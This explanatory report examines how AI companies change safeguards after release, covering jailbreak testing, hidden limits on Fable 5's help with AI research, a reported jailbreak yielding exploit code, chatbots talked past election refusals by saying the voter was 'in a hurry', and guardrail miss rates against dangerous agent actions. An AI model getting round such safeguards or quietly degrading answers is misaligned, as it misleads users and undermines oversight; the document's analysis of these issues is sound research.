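OpenAI has said more about testing for attacks. Before launching GPT-5.6, it used over 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of harmful answers. It planned to continue the automated attacks after launch. When someone reports a jailbreak, staff reproduce it, add a fix and test again. However, the scores for prohibited content in the model's system card come from testing the model without its surrounding filters. OpenAI does this to make sure the model itself is safe, but it means that changing the filters would not affect those scores.

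### Switching models during a conversation

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a router that could move a ChatGPT conversation to another model when the topic became sensitive or emotional. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that the router decides separately for each message and that the switch is temporary. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, but The Decoder reported that it did not otherwise notify them.

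According to The Decoder's *OpenAI will add new safety features to ChatGPT after criticism*, OpenAI wanted models that reason before answering to handle conversations with people in acute distress, because it considered those models' answers safer and more consistent. Some paying subscribers were angry that ChatGPT did not always use the model they had selected. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers".

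In June 2026, Anthropic went further with Fable 5 by limiting its help with building advanced AI. Unlike the model's visible switches for cybersecurity and biology, these limits "will not be visible to the user", according to the system card quoted by Willison (2026). Fable 5 would still answer, but less well than it could. Anthropic could do this by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal signals as it ran, or giving it a little extra training. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

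Anthropic argued that AI models could now speed up their own development, and that its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models. It said that enforcing this ban with safeguards would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". Researchers objected strongly, and the day after launch Anthropic kept the restriction but agreed to make it visible. It told Fortune (2026) that restricted requests would now visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason. In a statement to Wired, which Willison (2026) quotes, it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

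The dispute returned in November 2026, when a developer complained that Claude models sabotaged machine-learning research. Pearl (2026) reported in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* that an Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company did not degrade such answers "at serving time". The spokesperson added that Anthropic had limited some AI research skills when it trained Fable 5.2. This kind of restriction is in the weights, so it involves no switch between models that users could be notified of. A user cannot tell from a poor answer alone whether Anthropic trained the model to be worse at the task or the model made a mistake.

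### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic thought the finding was minor. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code.

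Anthropic nevertheless changed Fable 5's safeguards before bringing it back. Working with the government, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic reported no change to the underlying model and no new safeguard for Mythos 5, to which a set of US organisations regained access after government approval on 26 June.

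The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* (Washington Examiner) reported that it did so after Anthropic added safeguards, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) confirmed that Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The sequence suggests that the classifier helped end the ban, though it does not establish that the government made it a formal condition. If Anthropic was right about the Amazon report, the change did more to settle a dispute than to prevent attacks, and it left programmers with harmless requests worse off.

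Fable 5's safeguards changed repeatedly during its first two months.

| Date (2026) | Safeguards on Fable 5 | What Anthropic told users |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Strict filters for cybersecurity and biology; hidden limits on help with AI development | A notice for each filtered request; the hidden limits appeared in a 319-page system card |
| 10 June | Anthropic announces that it will make the hidden limits visible | Statements to the press |
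| 1 July | New cybersecurity classifier | A blog post, and a notice for each blocked request |
| 7 August | Narrower biology classifier; biology requests that it blocks go to Opus 5 | A blog post |

A hospital that tested Fable 5 on medical questions in early June and repeated the test in late August would have had very different results, although the product had the same name.

Anthropic also committed to sharing new safeguards with the government so that officials can test them. It is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. Anthropic plans to start deploying preliminary defences against the most serious jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. These defences would presumably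 reach users before outside testers had tried them.

### The election test

The day before the November 2026 US midterm elections, NPR reported that chatbots were giving voters wrong information (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The report drew partly on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of the chatbots' answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

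Anthropic responded that the researchers had done part of the work through its API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had found Claude's answers comparable on the API and the website. If that's right, missing safeguards do not explain most of the errors. Anthropic still conceded that the same model can run with safeguards on its own website and without them in another company's product.

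NPR posed as different New York voters and asked five chatbots for voting advice. All five refused at first, but four, including Claude, listed candidates after two or three prompts. Telling the chatbots that the voter was "in a hurry" overcame most of the refusals. Anthropic said that Claude had framed its lists as responses to the criteria in the prompts, and that the company had recently updated the default instructions on Claude.ai to improve such answers. Such updates don't reach the API, so a local newspaper that had used it to build a voter guide on Claude would not have received the update, and its editors would have had to write their own instructions.

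Anthropic described its election safeguards twice before the 2026 midterms, in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) and *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). The second post, from October, reported that in a one-week sample from September, about 0.01% of US Claude conversations asked for advice on whom or what to vote for, while 0.51% concerned elections or voting in general. The general share had risen to more than 5% by Election Day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). People were also much more likely to ask for help deciding in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races. The September sample is therefore weak evidence of how many voters relied on Claude's advice when they filled in their ballots.

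### Who approves the changes

OpenAI has acknowledged that it released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, and Anthropic has described how its staff rewrote the biology classifier's rules. In these accounts, neither company says which person or committee has the final say over a new prompt or filter. The government's role in June 2026 was unusual because an outside body tested the new safeguards before the product returned.

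There is no public evidence that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google lets safeguards in its main products change their own rules or weights without human approval. Some of the surrounding work is automatic. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-Red is a model that learns to find new attacks by practising against other models, but OpenAI presents it as a way to test defences, not to install new ones. The published results for Google's LiSA come only from simulations. The lack of evidence is only weak reassurance, because the companies disclose so little about how they approve changes, and users may not be able to tell an automatic update from one that people reviewed.

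### The case for notice

Companies need to fix overly strict filters and gaps in safeguards quickly, which leaves little time for consultation. They also have reason to keep some details private, because publishing a filter's exact rules would help people evade it.

Critics of Fable 5's hidden limits expected a tool to either do what they asked or tell them that it wouldn't, Fortune (2026) reported. Without a notice, a researcher who received a deliberately weakened answer might spend days looking for an error in their own work.

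Outside testers also need notice of changes. States United's *AI and Elections* describes a study of how AI products answer voters' questions. Around 2 February 2026, during the study, Google's AI search began returning lists of links instead of written summaries, and the change seemed more pronounced for questions about elections. When the researchers asked the product why, its answer mentioned both accuracy and making AI search more profitable. A chatbot's explanation of its own update is poor evidence because it may have no access to the company's reasons, so a dated public notice would have been far more useful.

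A company could meet much of this demand without helping attackers. For instance, it could announce when it changed its election instructions but keep the wording private. Notices about individual requests are harder to give safely, because they show an attacker which attempts the filter caught. But Anthropic already gives such notices for cybersecurity and biology, where it considers misuse most dangerous, so it's difficult to see why less dangerous subjects would need more secrecy. Silence may be most justified when ChatGPT routes people in distress to another model, because they might take a notice as a rejection. OpenAI could still explain the router in the settings and let users look up afterwards which model answered them.

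## Why tests done before release stop applying

A customer can learn from a dated notice that a safeguard has changed, but not which earlier test results still hold. A pre-release test shows only how often one snapshot of a model, behind one version of a safeguard, gave harmful answers to one set of requests. If the model, the safeguard or the requests change, the company is relying on a test done under different conditions.

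Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate depends on the model, how the testers tried to provoke harm, and how they scored the answers, so the rate can change while the model stays the same.

Test results can depend heavily on which requests are used. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that check an AI agent's proposed actions before they are carried out. One safeguard, a set of 174 fixed text patterns, missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in two collections that its makers had used to improve it. It missed 53% in a third collection, which covered cloud services and other subjects outside its intended range.

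Test results can also depend on staffing, because some safeguards can refer an action to a person instead of allowing or blocking it. In Yang's study, one such safeguard, a language model acting as a judge, missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if every referral counted as a catch and 9.8% if none did. If a company stops staffing its review queue, a result that counted referrals as catches no longer applies, even if the software hasn't changed.

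### What happens when the miss rate rises

Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer to 10% of hostile requests, and the guardrail misses 2% of those answers. The share of hostile requests that end in a harmful answer reaching the user is:

10% × 2% = 0.2%

An update then raises the guardrail's miss rate to 6%:

10% × 6% = 0.6%

Out of 100,000 hostile requests, 600 now succeed instead of 200. The model is unchanged, so a developer that published the 10% figure, which covers the model alone, would still be correct. OpenAI's scores for prohibited content also cover only the model.

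In an archived set of verdicts, recorded as coming from Claude Sonnet 4.6, an AI judge missed 6.8% of dangerous actions. When Yang collected the verdicts again using Claude Sonnet 5, the judge missed 17.0%. The judge's instructions had also changed slightly, so the new model may not explain the whole difference.

The multiplication is exact only if someone measured the 2% on harmful answers from this particular model. If the guardrail's supplier measured it separately, on all hostile requests, the two test results are compatible with very different outcomes. The model might fail on every request that the guardrail misses, in which case 2% get through, ten times the calculated figure, or the two might never fail on the same request, in which case none do.

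Yang measured how often two safeguards missed the same actions in a set of 560 dangerous ones. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5%. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. When a judge was combined with the text patterns, 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors. Language models seem to struggle with many of the same cases, although the study could not establish how much of the overlap came from the difficulty of the cases. Nobody was adapting the actions to defeat these safeguards, so the figures are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

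Because of this overlap, an update can improve a guardrail's own test score without making the product safer. Adding patterns for cloud services reduced the share of dangerous actions that the pattern-based safeguard missed from 13.9% to 11.1%. But every group of three judges in the study already caught the additional actions it caught, so combining the new patterns with those judges gave no extra protection.

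Shared weaknesses are also hardest to measure in the best safeguards. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one guardrail blocked 96% of attacks on one model, which left too few failures to show whether its weaknesses overlapped with those of the other safeguards.

### Counting changed decisions

A company can run a regression set, a fixed set of test requests, before and after each update and see which decisions differ. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define the drift between two versions as:

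drift = Pr[g_old(*x*) ≠ g_new(*x*)]

Here *x* is a request, and *g* is the decision a version makes about it, such as answering, refusing or passing it to a person. Pr is the probability across the requests the product receives. The company estimates it from the share of changed decisions in the regression set.

Suppose the set has 2,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and an update changes ten decisions. Drift is 10 ÷ 2,000, or 0.5%, regardless of which decisions changed.

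| The ten changed decisions | Drift | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful requests newly allowed | 0.5% | Miss rate rises by 10 percentage points |
| Ten harmful requests newly refused | 0.5% | Miss rate falls by 10 points |
| Five harmful requests newly allowed, five newly refused | 0.5% | Miss rate stays the same, with five new gaps |
| Ten harmless requests newly refused | 0.5% | Wrongful refusals rise by about 0.5 points |

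A company that accepted every update with less than 1% drift would accept all four. Abbas and colleagues intend drift for finding the requests that need inspection, so a company misuses it by treating it as a pass mark.

Drift also doesn't measure changes in the content of an answer. The recruitment tool ranks applicants both before and after its guardrail adopts the rule on career gaps. If g records only whether the tool produced a ranking, drift is zero, even though women who took time off during pregnancy have dropped down the list. Someone would have to compare the rankings themselves to notice the change, using a regression set that includes applicants with such gaps.

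The same version of a model can answer a request in one run and refuse it in the next. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1 to repeat Wikipedia's article on anti-abortion movements in 100 separate runs, and it refused in 75. At that rate, two runs would disagree 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25) without any update. A changed decision on a borderline request is therefore weak evidence of a policy change unless the request has been run many times.

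### Rare failures and small steps

If a product gives harmful answers at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough clean trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3 ÷ *p*

| Harm rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
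| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Kaur, who gives these figures, applies the same calculation to AdvBench, a public collection of 520 harmful prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to them, the test shows only that its rate of harmful answers to such prompts is probably below 0.57%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

After a million test runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.00053%, according to *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026). If a developer reports a 0% failure rate without the number of trials, readers cannot calculate how high the true rate could be. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that some published results omit this number.

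The trial counts are also minimums, because test writers often produce many similar requests from one template. With 25 requests per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, Kaur's correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4, so 2,995 requests would count as about 880 independent ones.

All of this applies to one version of a safeguard. For a guardrail that changes every night, as LiSA can, ruling out a 0.1% harm rate for each version would take about 90,000 clean trials a month. Rerunning a regression set takes much less work, but an update that newly allows none of the set's 100 harmful requests could still have raised the miss rate by almost 3 percentage points.

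Small losses can also add up unnoticed. The rise from 2% to 6% might come from ten updates that each add 0.4 percentage points. With 100 harmful requests in the regression set, most of these updates would change no decisions and a few would change one. The company would see the combined effect, about four newly allowed requests, only if it compared the tenth version with the original.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates how a series of approved updates can gradually make a diagnostic program worse, a problem known in drug research as "bio-creep". In the simulation, a manufacturer kept proposing new versions that alternated between lowering sensitivity (the share of ill patients the program detects) and lowering specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Each version was 2.5 points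 worse than the current one on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. Under an approval rule that tolerated losses of up to 5 points compared with the last approved version, both measures fell from 0.79 to 0.72 after about nine updates. Rules that compared each proposal with every earlier approved version kept both at about 0.78.

Comparing every version only with the original does not protect later gains. In another simulation, the proposals improved for a while, then alternately declined and recovered. When versions were compared only with the original, the program lost much of what it had gained, and both measures ended at 0.75, compared with 0.80 under the stricter rules. Sangfor's release rule also allows a loss of up to 5 points on earlier threats, so it matters whether the company measures that loss from the previous version or from the best one so far.

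### Detecting changes from outside

Customers rarely see a company's update records, but they can check the product for signs of a change. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for such signs in the probabilities that a model calculates for each possible next token, or piece of text. Some APIs return the logarithms of these probabilities along with the answer. They monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers serve particular models, across ten providers by sending the single letter "x" every hour and asking for one token in reply.

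The probabilities fluctuate even when nobody has changed anything. The researchers therefore compared averages over neighbouring groups of 24 replies and counted only jumps far outside an endpoint's usual variation. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The method costs about $0.14 per endpoint per year at GPT-4.1's prices, and in laboratory tests it could detect a single step of extra training.

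Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with public weights, where customers might think they know exactly what they are using. The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. Without the providers' help, the researchers cannot tell how many of the 37 involved new weights, because new chips or a new software library can produce the same signal.

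*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model using prompts on which it is almost evenly split between two first tokens. A tiny change in the weights can change which token is more likely. The method doesn't need log probabilities, which were returned by only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the provider Together AI had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to an entirely different model.

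These methods are bad at detecting changes to a model's safeguards, though they detect changes to the model itself well. Filters don't block a harmless input like the letter "x", so the reply stays the same if a company loosens a filter's threshold, adds a word to a blocklist or starts sending biology questions to a weaker model. A stored rule that the software looks up only for relevant requests is equally hard to detect. A new system prompt is easier to detect because it accompanies every request, but Anthropic's prompt updates for its apps don't apply to the API, where these tests run. Outsiders also can't send requests to the retailer's copy of the recruitment tool.

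To detect a change in safety policy, a tester has to send requests that the policy affects. Dai and colleagues built AI Watchman, which asks models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 social and political topics and records the refusals. It also runs the articles through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a filter that other companies can use. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. OpenAI had announced no such change, and neither GPT-5 nor the moderation endpoint showed a similar rise.

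That finding deserves some caution. The researchers collected about ten articles per topic, so the increase amounts to roughly four articles. Text length was a stated reason in about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals, and it may have nothing to do with safety. Each round of testing takes around ten days, so the system could easily miss a change as brief as the emergency prompt that OpenAI gave GPT-4o.

### Testing each update before it takes effect

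A company that builds on another firm's model can catch more problems by testing each update before adopting it. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that the company write down what the model must do, group its test requests by type of risk, and set a threshold for each group. A programming assistant, for example, might need to pass 95% of its tests on database code, format 100% of its structured output correctly and produce no security violations. If an update misses any threshold, staff review it before the company adopts it.

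Setting a separate threshold for each area prevents a large improvement in one from hiding a serious loss in another. In a small trial with 25 prompts and seven Claude models, the code for logging in and querying databases was mostly stable across models, while structured output changed much more. The researchers ran each prompt only three to five times and chose their thresholds by intuition, and they acknowledge that nobody has a good method for setting them yet.

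For a guardrail, the gate should count harmful requests newly allowed separately from harmless ones newly refused, and compare each new version with the latest approved version and earlier ones. It should also include some fresh requests, as Abbas and colleagues recommend, because software that updates itself to pass a fixed test may get better only at that test. At the 0.75 seconds per case reported for Latent Policy Guardrail, running 2,000 requests five times each takes about two hours, which is fast enough for a guardrail that updates nightly.

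A test meant to block bad updates is of little use if the customer cannot hold an update back. Some providers change a hosted model or its filters without changing its name, so the customer's test can only reveal a problem after the change. The customer may also be testing a different model from the one they requested. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 in 112 batches, and in 50 of them an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. In 36 of the 50, the only sign was a data field naming the model that answered. The substitutions were concentrated in the collection on cloud services, secrets and network access, so Anthropic's automatic switching for cybersecurity requests is a plausible cause.

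### Testing the process instead of the version

Retesting every version is expensive, so a supplier might propose to test its updating process once instead. The supplier would argue that if the process reliably rejects bad updates, nobody needs to examine each version. Feng and colleagues studied this idea after the US Food and Drug Administration proposed in 2019 to approve manufacturers' update procedures in advance.

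The argument is partly right. The simulations exposed a flaw in comparing each version only with the last one. Testing a single update would not have revealed this flaw, because each update passed. Guardrail suppliers should run similar experiments, such as sending LiSA five coordinated false reports to see which rules it adopts.

But an evaluation of a process may stop applying when conditions change. The stricter approval rules worked well while the simulated patients stayed similar. When the researchers let the relative performance of different versions vary over time, bad updates could look good when tested. The program ended with a sensitivity of 0.63 under one of the strict rules, compared with 0.77 if the manufacturer had never updated it. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that such statistical guarantees hold only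 if the distribution of the data stays the same. Guardrails are harder to evaluate than diagnostic software because attackers change their requests in response to the safeguard.

The process also needs good information about its own mistakes. A hospital can often check a program's result against a later diagnosis, but a guardrail that learns from user reports has no such check on harmful answers that users wanted, because those users are unlikely to report them. The supplier can also change the process itself, for example by replacing the model that drafts new rules, which makes earlier evaluations of it out of date.

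Even a well-tested process supports only a claim about its releases in general. One bad release in a hundred might be an excellent record, but that record doesn't show whether a faulty version of the recruitment tool ranked a particular applicant too low. To find out, someone has to run the version that ranked her again, which is possible only if the supplier kept it.

Feng and colleagues suggest combining automatic approval for routine updates with a thorough expert review every couple of years. That interval is far too long for a guardrail under attack. A supplier could instead require a full test whenever the current version's decisions differ from those of the last fully tested version on more than a set number of harmful requests. It could also require a person to approve any rule that loosens the policy in a sensitive area such as hiring. The career-gap rule would then have needed approval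 even if it changed no decision in the regression set.

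## What model cards and safety reports say after a change

People outside an AI company mostly learn how a model did in safety tests from the model card or safety report that the company publishes at release. It describes the model as it was when the tests ended, so after an update, readers need to know which version it covers and what has changed since.

### Model cards and system cards

In 2019, researchers led by Margaret Mitchell introduced the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model. It lists the model's intended uses, test data, scores and known limitations.

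A system card is supposed to cover the whole product, including its safety measures. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) says Meta formalised the idea, arguing that risk arises from the data, the model and the product together. Meta has published 22 system cards for the AI behind Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their main models, Google mostly publishes model cards, and Microsoft has similar documents called Transparency Notes.

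Despite their name, most system cards mainly describe the model. Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat criticize the cards for leaving out much of the surrounding software, such as guardrails, databases and access controls. If an assistant answers questions from a company's files, for instance, the risk may depend more on who can open those files than on the model.

Developers have a practical reason to focus model cards on the model rather than its safeguards. Test results for a set of weights stay accurate until the weights change, but results for the safeguards could go out of date much sooner. However, users only have access to the model with some set of safeguards, so a card that describes the model correctly can still mislead them about the product.

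### The "Silent Updates" study

In an August 2026 study, Abraham and Bucknall tried to connect companies' published safety reports to the products those companies were running. They scored nine developers that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also scored seven hosts, which run models from several developers: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

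One researcher scored each developer on 29 questions about version names, changelogs, differences between chatbot and API, the retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. Hosts had four questions of their own. The scorer used only public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source, a date and a quotation for every score. The other researcher checked whether this evidence supported the scores, but did not score the companies again. If every developer scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

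The developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI had the most points (23) and Meta the fewest (8). Cohere earned 22 points, but a slightly higher share of its available points than OpenAI, because the two questions about consumer chatbots did not apply to it. Six of the seven hosts got three points out of four, and Fireworks AI got two.

These totals are only a rough guide to whether a developer's safety report is up to date, because the developer can also earn points for giving long notice before it retires a model. The answers to individual questions are more useful.

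| What outsiders can find or do | Developers |
|---|---|
| See a version or date in the API's model names | 9 of 9 |
| Read a changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Read numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Compare the safety of successive versions | 6 of 9 |
| Find instructions for using one fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Run and publish their own benchmarks under the terms of service | 3 of 9 |
| See safety-relevant changes marked in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
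| Look up which snapshot a general model name currently refers to | 2 of 9 |
| Learn exactly which snapshot the safety tests used | 1 of 9, in part |
| Match a response from the API to the evaluation of the version that produced it | 0 of 9 |
| Find a content policy tied to a particular model version | 0 of 9 |
| Learn which snapshot the consumer chatbot is running | 0 of 7 |

Most of these companies test their models and publish the results, but readers can't confirm that the results apply to the model they are using. Changelogs record launches and prices better than they record changes in an existing model's behavior. Only three or four developers document such changes (the paper gives both numbers).

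General model names add to the confusion. DeepSeek's API has offered a model called "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. Over 19 months, the name referred to ten successive releases. A customer who requested "deepseek-chat" throughout would have used all ten without changing any code.

### How close the best developer comes

Anthropic is the only developer that names the snapshot it tested. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, each of its full model names has referred to one fixed version, and the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. For some tests of dangerous capabilities, however, the card gives the highest score from several internal snapshots, including some with safeguards removed. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those scores do not describe the released model.

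Anthropic still scored zero for matching a response to its evaluation, though the score depends on how strictly one reads the question. Under the scoring guide, the test is whether an outsider can use public information to connect the API's model to a published evaluation. A customer who requests Claude Opus 4.7 by its full name can arguably do that. But Abraham and Bucknall justify the zero with a stricter test, whether the outsider can verify that the weights, system prompt and classifiers are the ones Anthropic evaluated. No developer offers a way to verify this. The customer has to trust the model name that the API returns, and that name contains no information about the filters.

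The study's finding on content policies is based on documents such as OpenAI's Usage Policies and Anthropic's Acceptable Use Policy, which apply to a company's whole service and mainly set out what customers may use it for. They don't contain the detailed rules that a classifier or guardrail applies, so tying them to model versions would only partly show which safety policy was in force.

### The GPT-5 example

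OpenAI's 40-page GPT-5 system card gives safety scores by category for several variants of the model. An auditor might want to check one of those scores a few months after release.

The card lists the tested models as "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". OpenAI's API offers dated snapshots, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card does not link them to those two names, so the auditor has to guess which snapshot to test. The Usage Policies are not tied to a snapshot either, so they don't help the auditor establish which rules applied during OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's terms also restrict developing competing products with its service, which could discourage some auditors from running the test.

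If the auditor gets a worse score than OpenAI did, OpenAI may have tested a different snapshot, changed a safeguard since its test, or made a mistake in that test. Nobody can tell which from public documents, so it would be unfair for the auditor to accuse OpenAI of anything, and OpenAI would have trouble clearing itself.

Hosting makes it even harder to match a report to the model in use. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but AWS Bedrock planned to offer it for another 143 days, until 10 September. Hosts may also use quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory and can change its answers. Only Together AI publishes the precision it uses for each model.

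### What the study could not establish

Abraham and Bucknall measured what companies disclose, so a company's score doesn't show how good its internal records are or whether it tests every update. The study also doesn't count silent updates, because nobody outside the companies can see most prompts, filters and routing rules.

A second scorer might also have reached different totals, since the evidence check did not measure agreement between scorers. Meta's API was partly closed to the public during the study, which may have contributed to the company's low score. The results cover a single period, and some companies may have improved since.

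Developers' contracts are a more lasting obstacle to outside testing. Cohere's terms prohibit benchmarking outright, and five other developers ban building competing products in language that could also cover benchmarking. In July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and the press reported that benchmarking was among the concerns. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to protect good-faith testing for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the company.

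### Three triggers for disclosure

Many rules require a company to act after a "material" or "substantial" change but don't define the term. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers that are more specific.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the model fully again |
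| Drift | A measurable change, above a set threshold, in the answers to a large collection of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, a classifier, document retrieval, routing, tool access, the tokenizer or the computing power allowed per answer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

OpenAI's late-night change to ChatGPT's system prompt in April 2025 and the new biology classifier that Anthropic gave Fable 5 in August 2026 would both have set off the component trigger. The classifier blocked far fewer biology requests, so it would probably have set off the capability trigger too, if the fixed safety tests included enough biology questions.

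The sycophantic GPT-4o update is a harder case because its release tests did not measure sycophancy, so a capability trigger based on the same tests would have missed it. The drift trigger might have caught the change in tone, depending on the prompts and the threshold. Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations, and they warn that companies may tune a product to the chosen tests while its untested behavior changes. Secret or rotating test questions would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

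The component trigger is the most dependable of the three because a company knows when its staff have edited a prompt, without having to measure anything. The trigger works less well for safeguards that update themselves. LiSA can add up to three general rules every night, and MetaSC rewrites its instruction after every exchange. Companies with such products would do better to disclose how the updating works, keep a complete log for auditors, and publish a notice when the accumulated changes pass a threshold.

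The capability trigger also applies when a model starts refusing significantly more requests, so a company that tightens a filter overnight to stop an attack would have to do a full evaluation. To avoid discouraging such repairs, regulators could let companies tighten a filter first and evaluate afterwards, but require evaluation before they loosen one.

### System cards with a change log

Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose a system card that changes along with the product. In their invented example, users of a health chatbot get dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The company gives the problem an identifier, much as security researchers number software flaws. Engineers then make a guardrail's prompt more sensitive to celebrity names in medical questions and add a line to the chatbot's system prompt telling it to defer to a medical professional.

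The model card moves from version 1.2 to 1.3, even though the model's weights stay the same. Its change log gives the date (23 July 2025), the problem, a summary of the fix and the affected components. A hospital that had tested the chatbot in June could see at once that its results were out of date.

However, the sample log contains no test results from before and after the repair. The hospital would learn that the guardrail had become more sensitive, but not how many harmless questions it now blocked. The entry for version 1.2 is a bigger problem because it says that engineers adjusted the model's parameters to make it faster and that "No safety components were affected." Adjusting a model can change what it refuses even if nobody touches the safeguards, so that sentence could falsely reassure readers unless the company had also run a regression set.

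Maintaining such a card by hand would be tedious, so Sidhpurwala and colleagues want software to generate it from the files that engineers already use to build and release the product. The same software could block a release if the guardrail had reverted to an older version or if a known problem had no recorded remedy. Companies would assign their own identifiers until a central body existed, which Sidhpurwala and colleagues acknowledge could cause overlapping numbers and confusion.

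### Machine-readable policy cards

A policy card contains the rules themselves, unlike a change log, which describes what a company did. Mavračić designed the format in *Policy Cards* (2025) so that an AI agent, its operator and an auditor can all read the same file. Each rule specifies an actor, an action, its target and a condition, and whether to allow, deny or escalate the action. The card has an owner, a version number and a creation date. Any exception to a rule needs a named approver, a justification and an expiry date.

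A validator checks the file automatically and rejects, for example, a card that expires before it takes effect or requires evidence the system does not log. Auditors can compare two versions line by line.

For the recruitment tool, this kind of comparison would have shown a new "allow" rule about career gaps and the date it appeared, but not that the rule was bad. The validator checks that a rule is complete and properly formed, so the career-gap rule could easily have passed.

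Version numbers and automatic validation are not enough to keep a policy card accurate when a language model has to interpret the rules, although Mavračić expects them to prevent "silent drift" between the documented rules and the running system. In Li and colleagues' tests, DynaGuard-8B kept applying most deleted rules, so even a perfectly maintained policy card could describe rules that a guardrail no longer follows or never followed. A policy card is more reliable if ordinary software enforces its rules, as it does for Claude Code's tool permissions.

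### Content-hashed versions

Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies each version of a model by a content hash, a short code calculated from the files. Changing even one bit produces a different code. Old versions stay available, so an evaluator who notes the code during a test can later request the identical version. Abraham and Bucknall found no other company in their sample that offered this.

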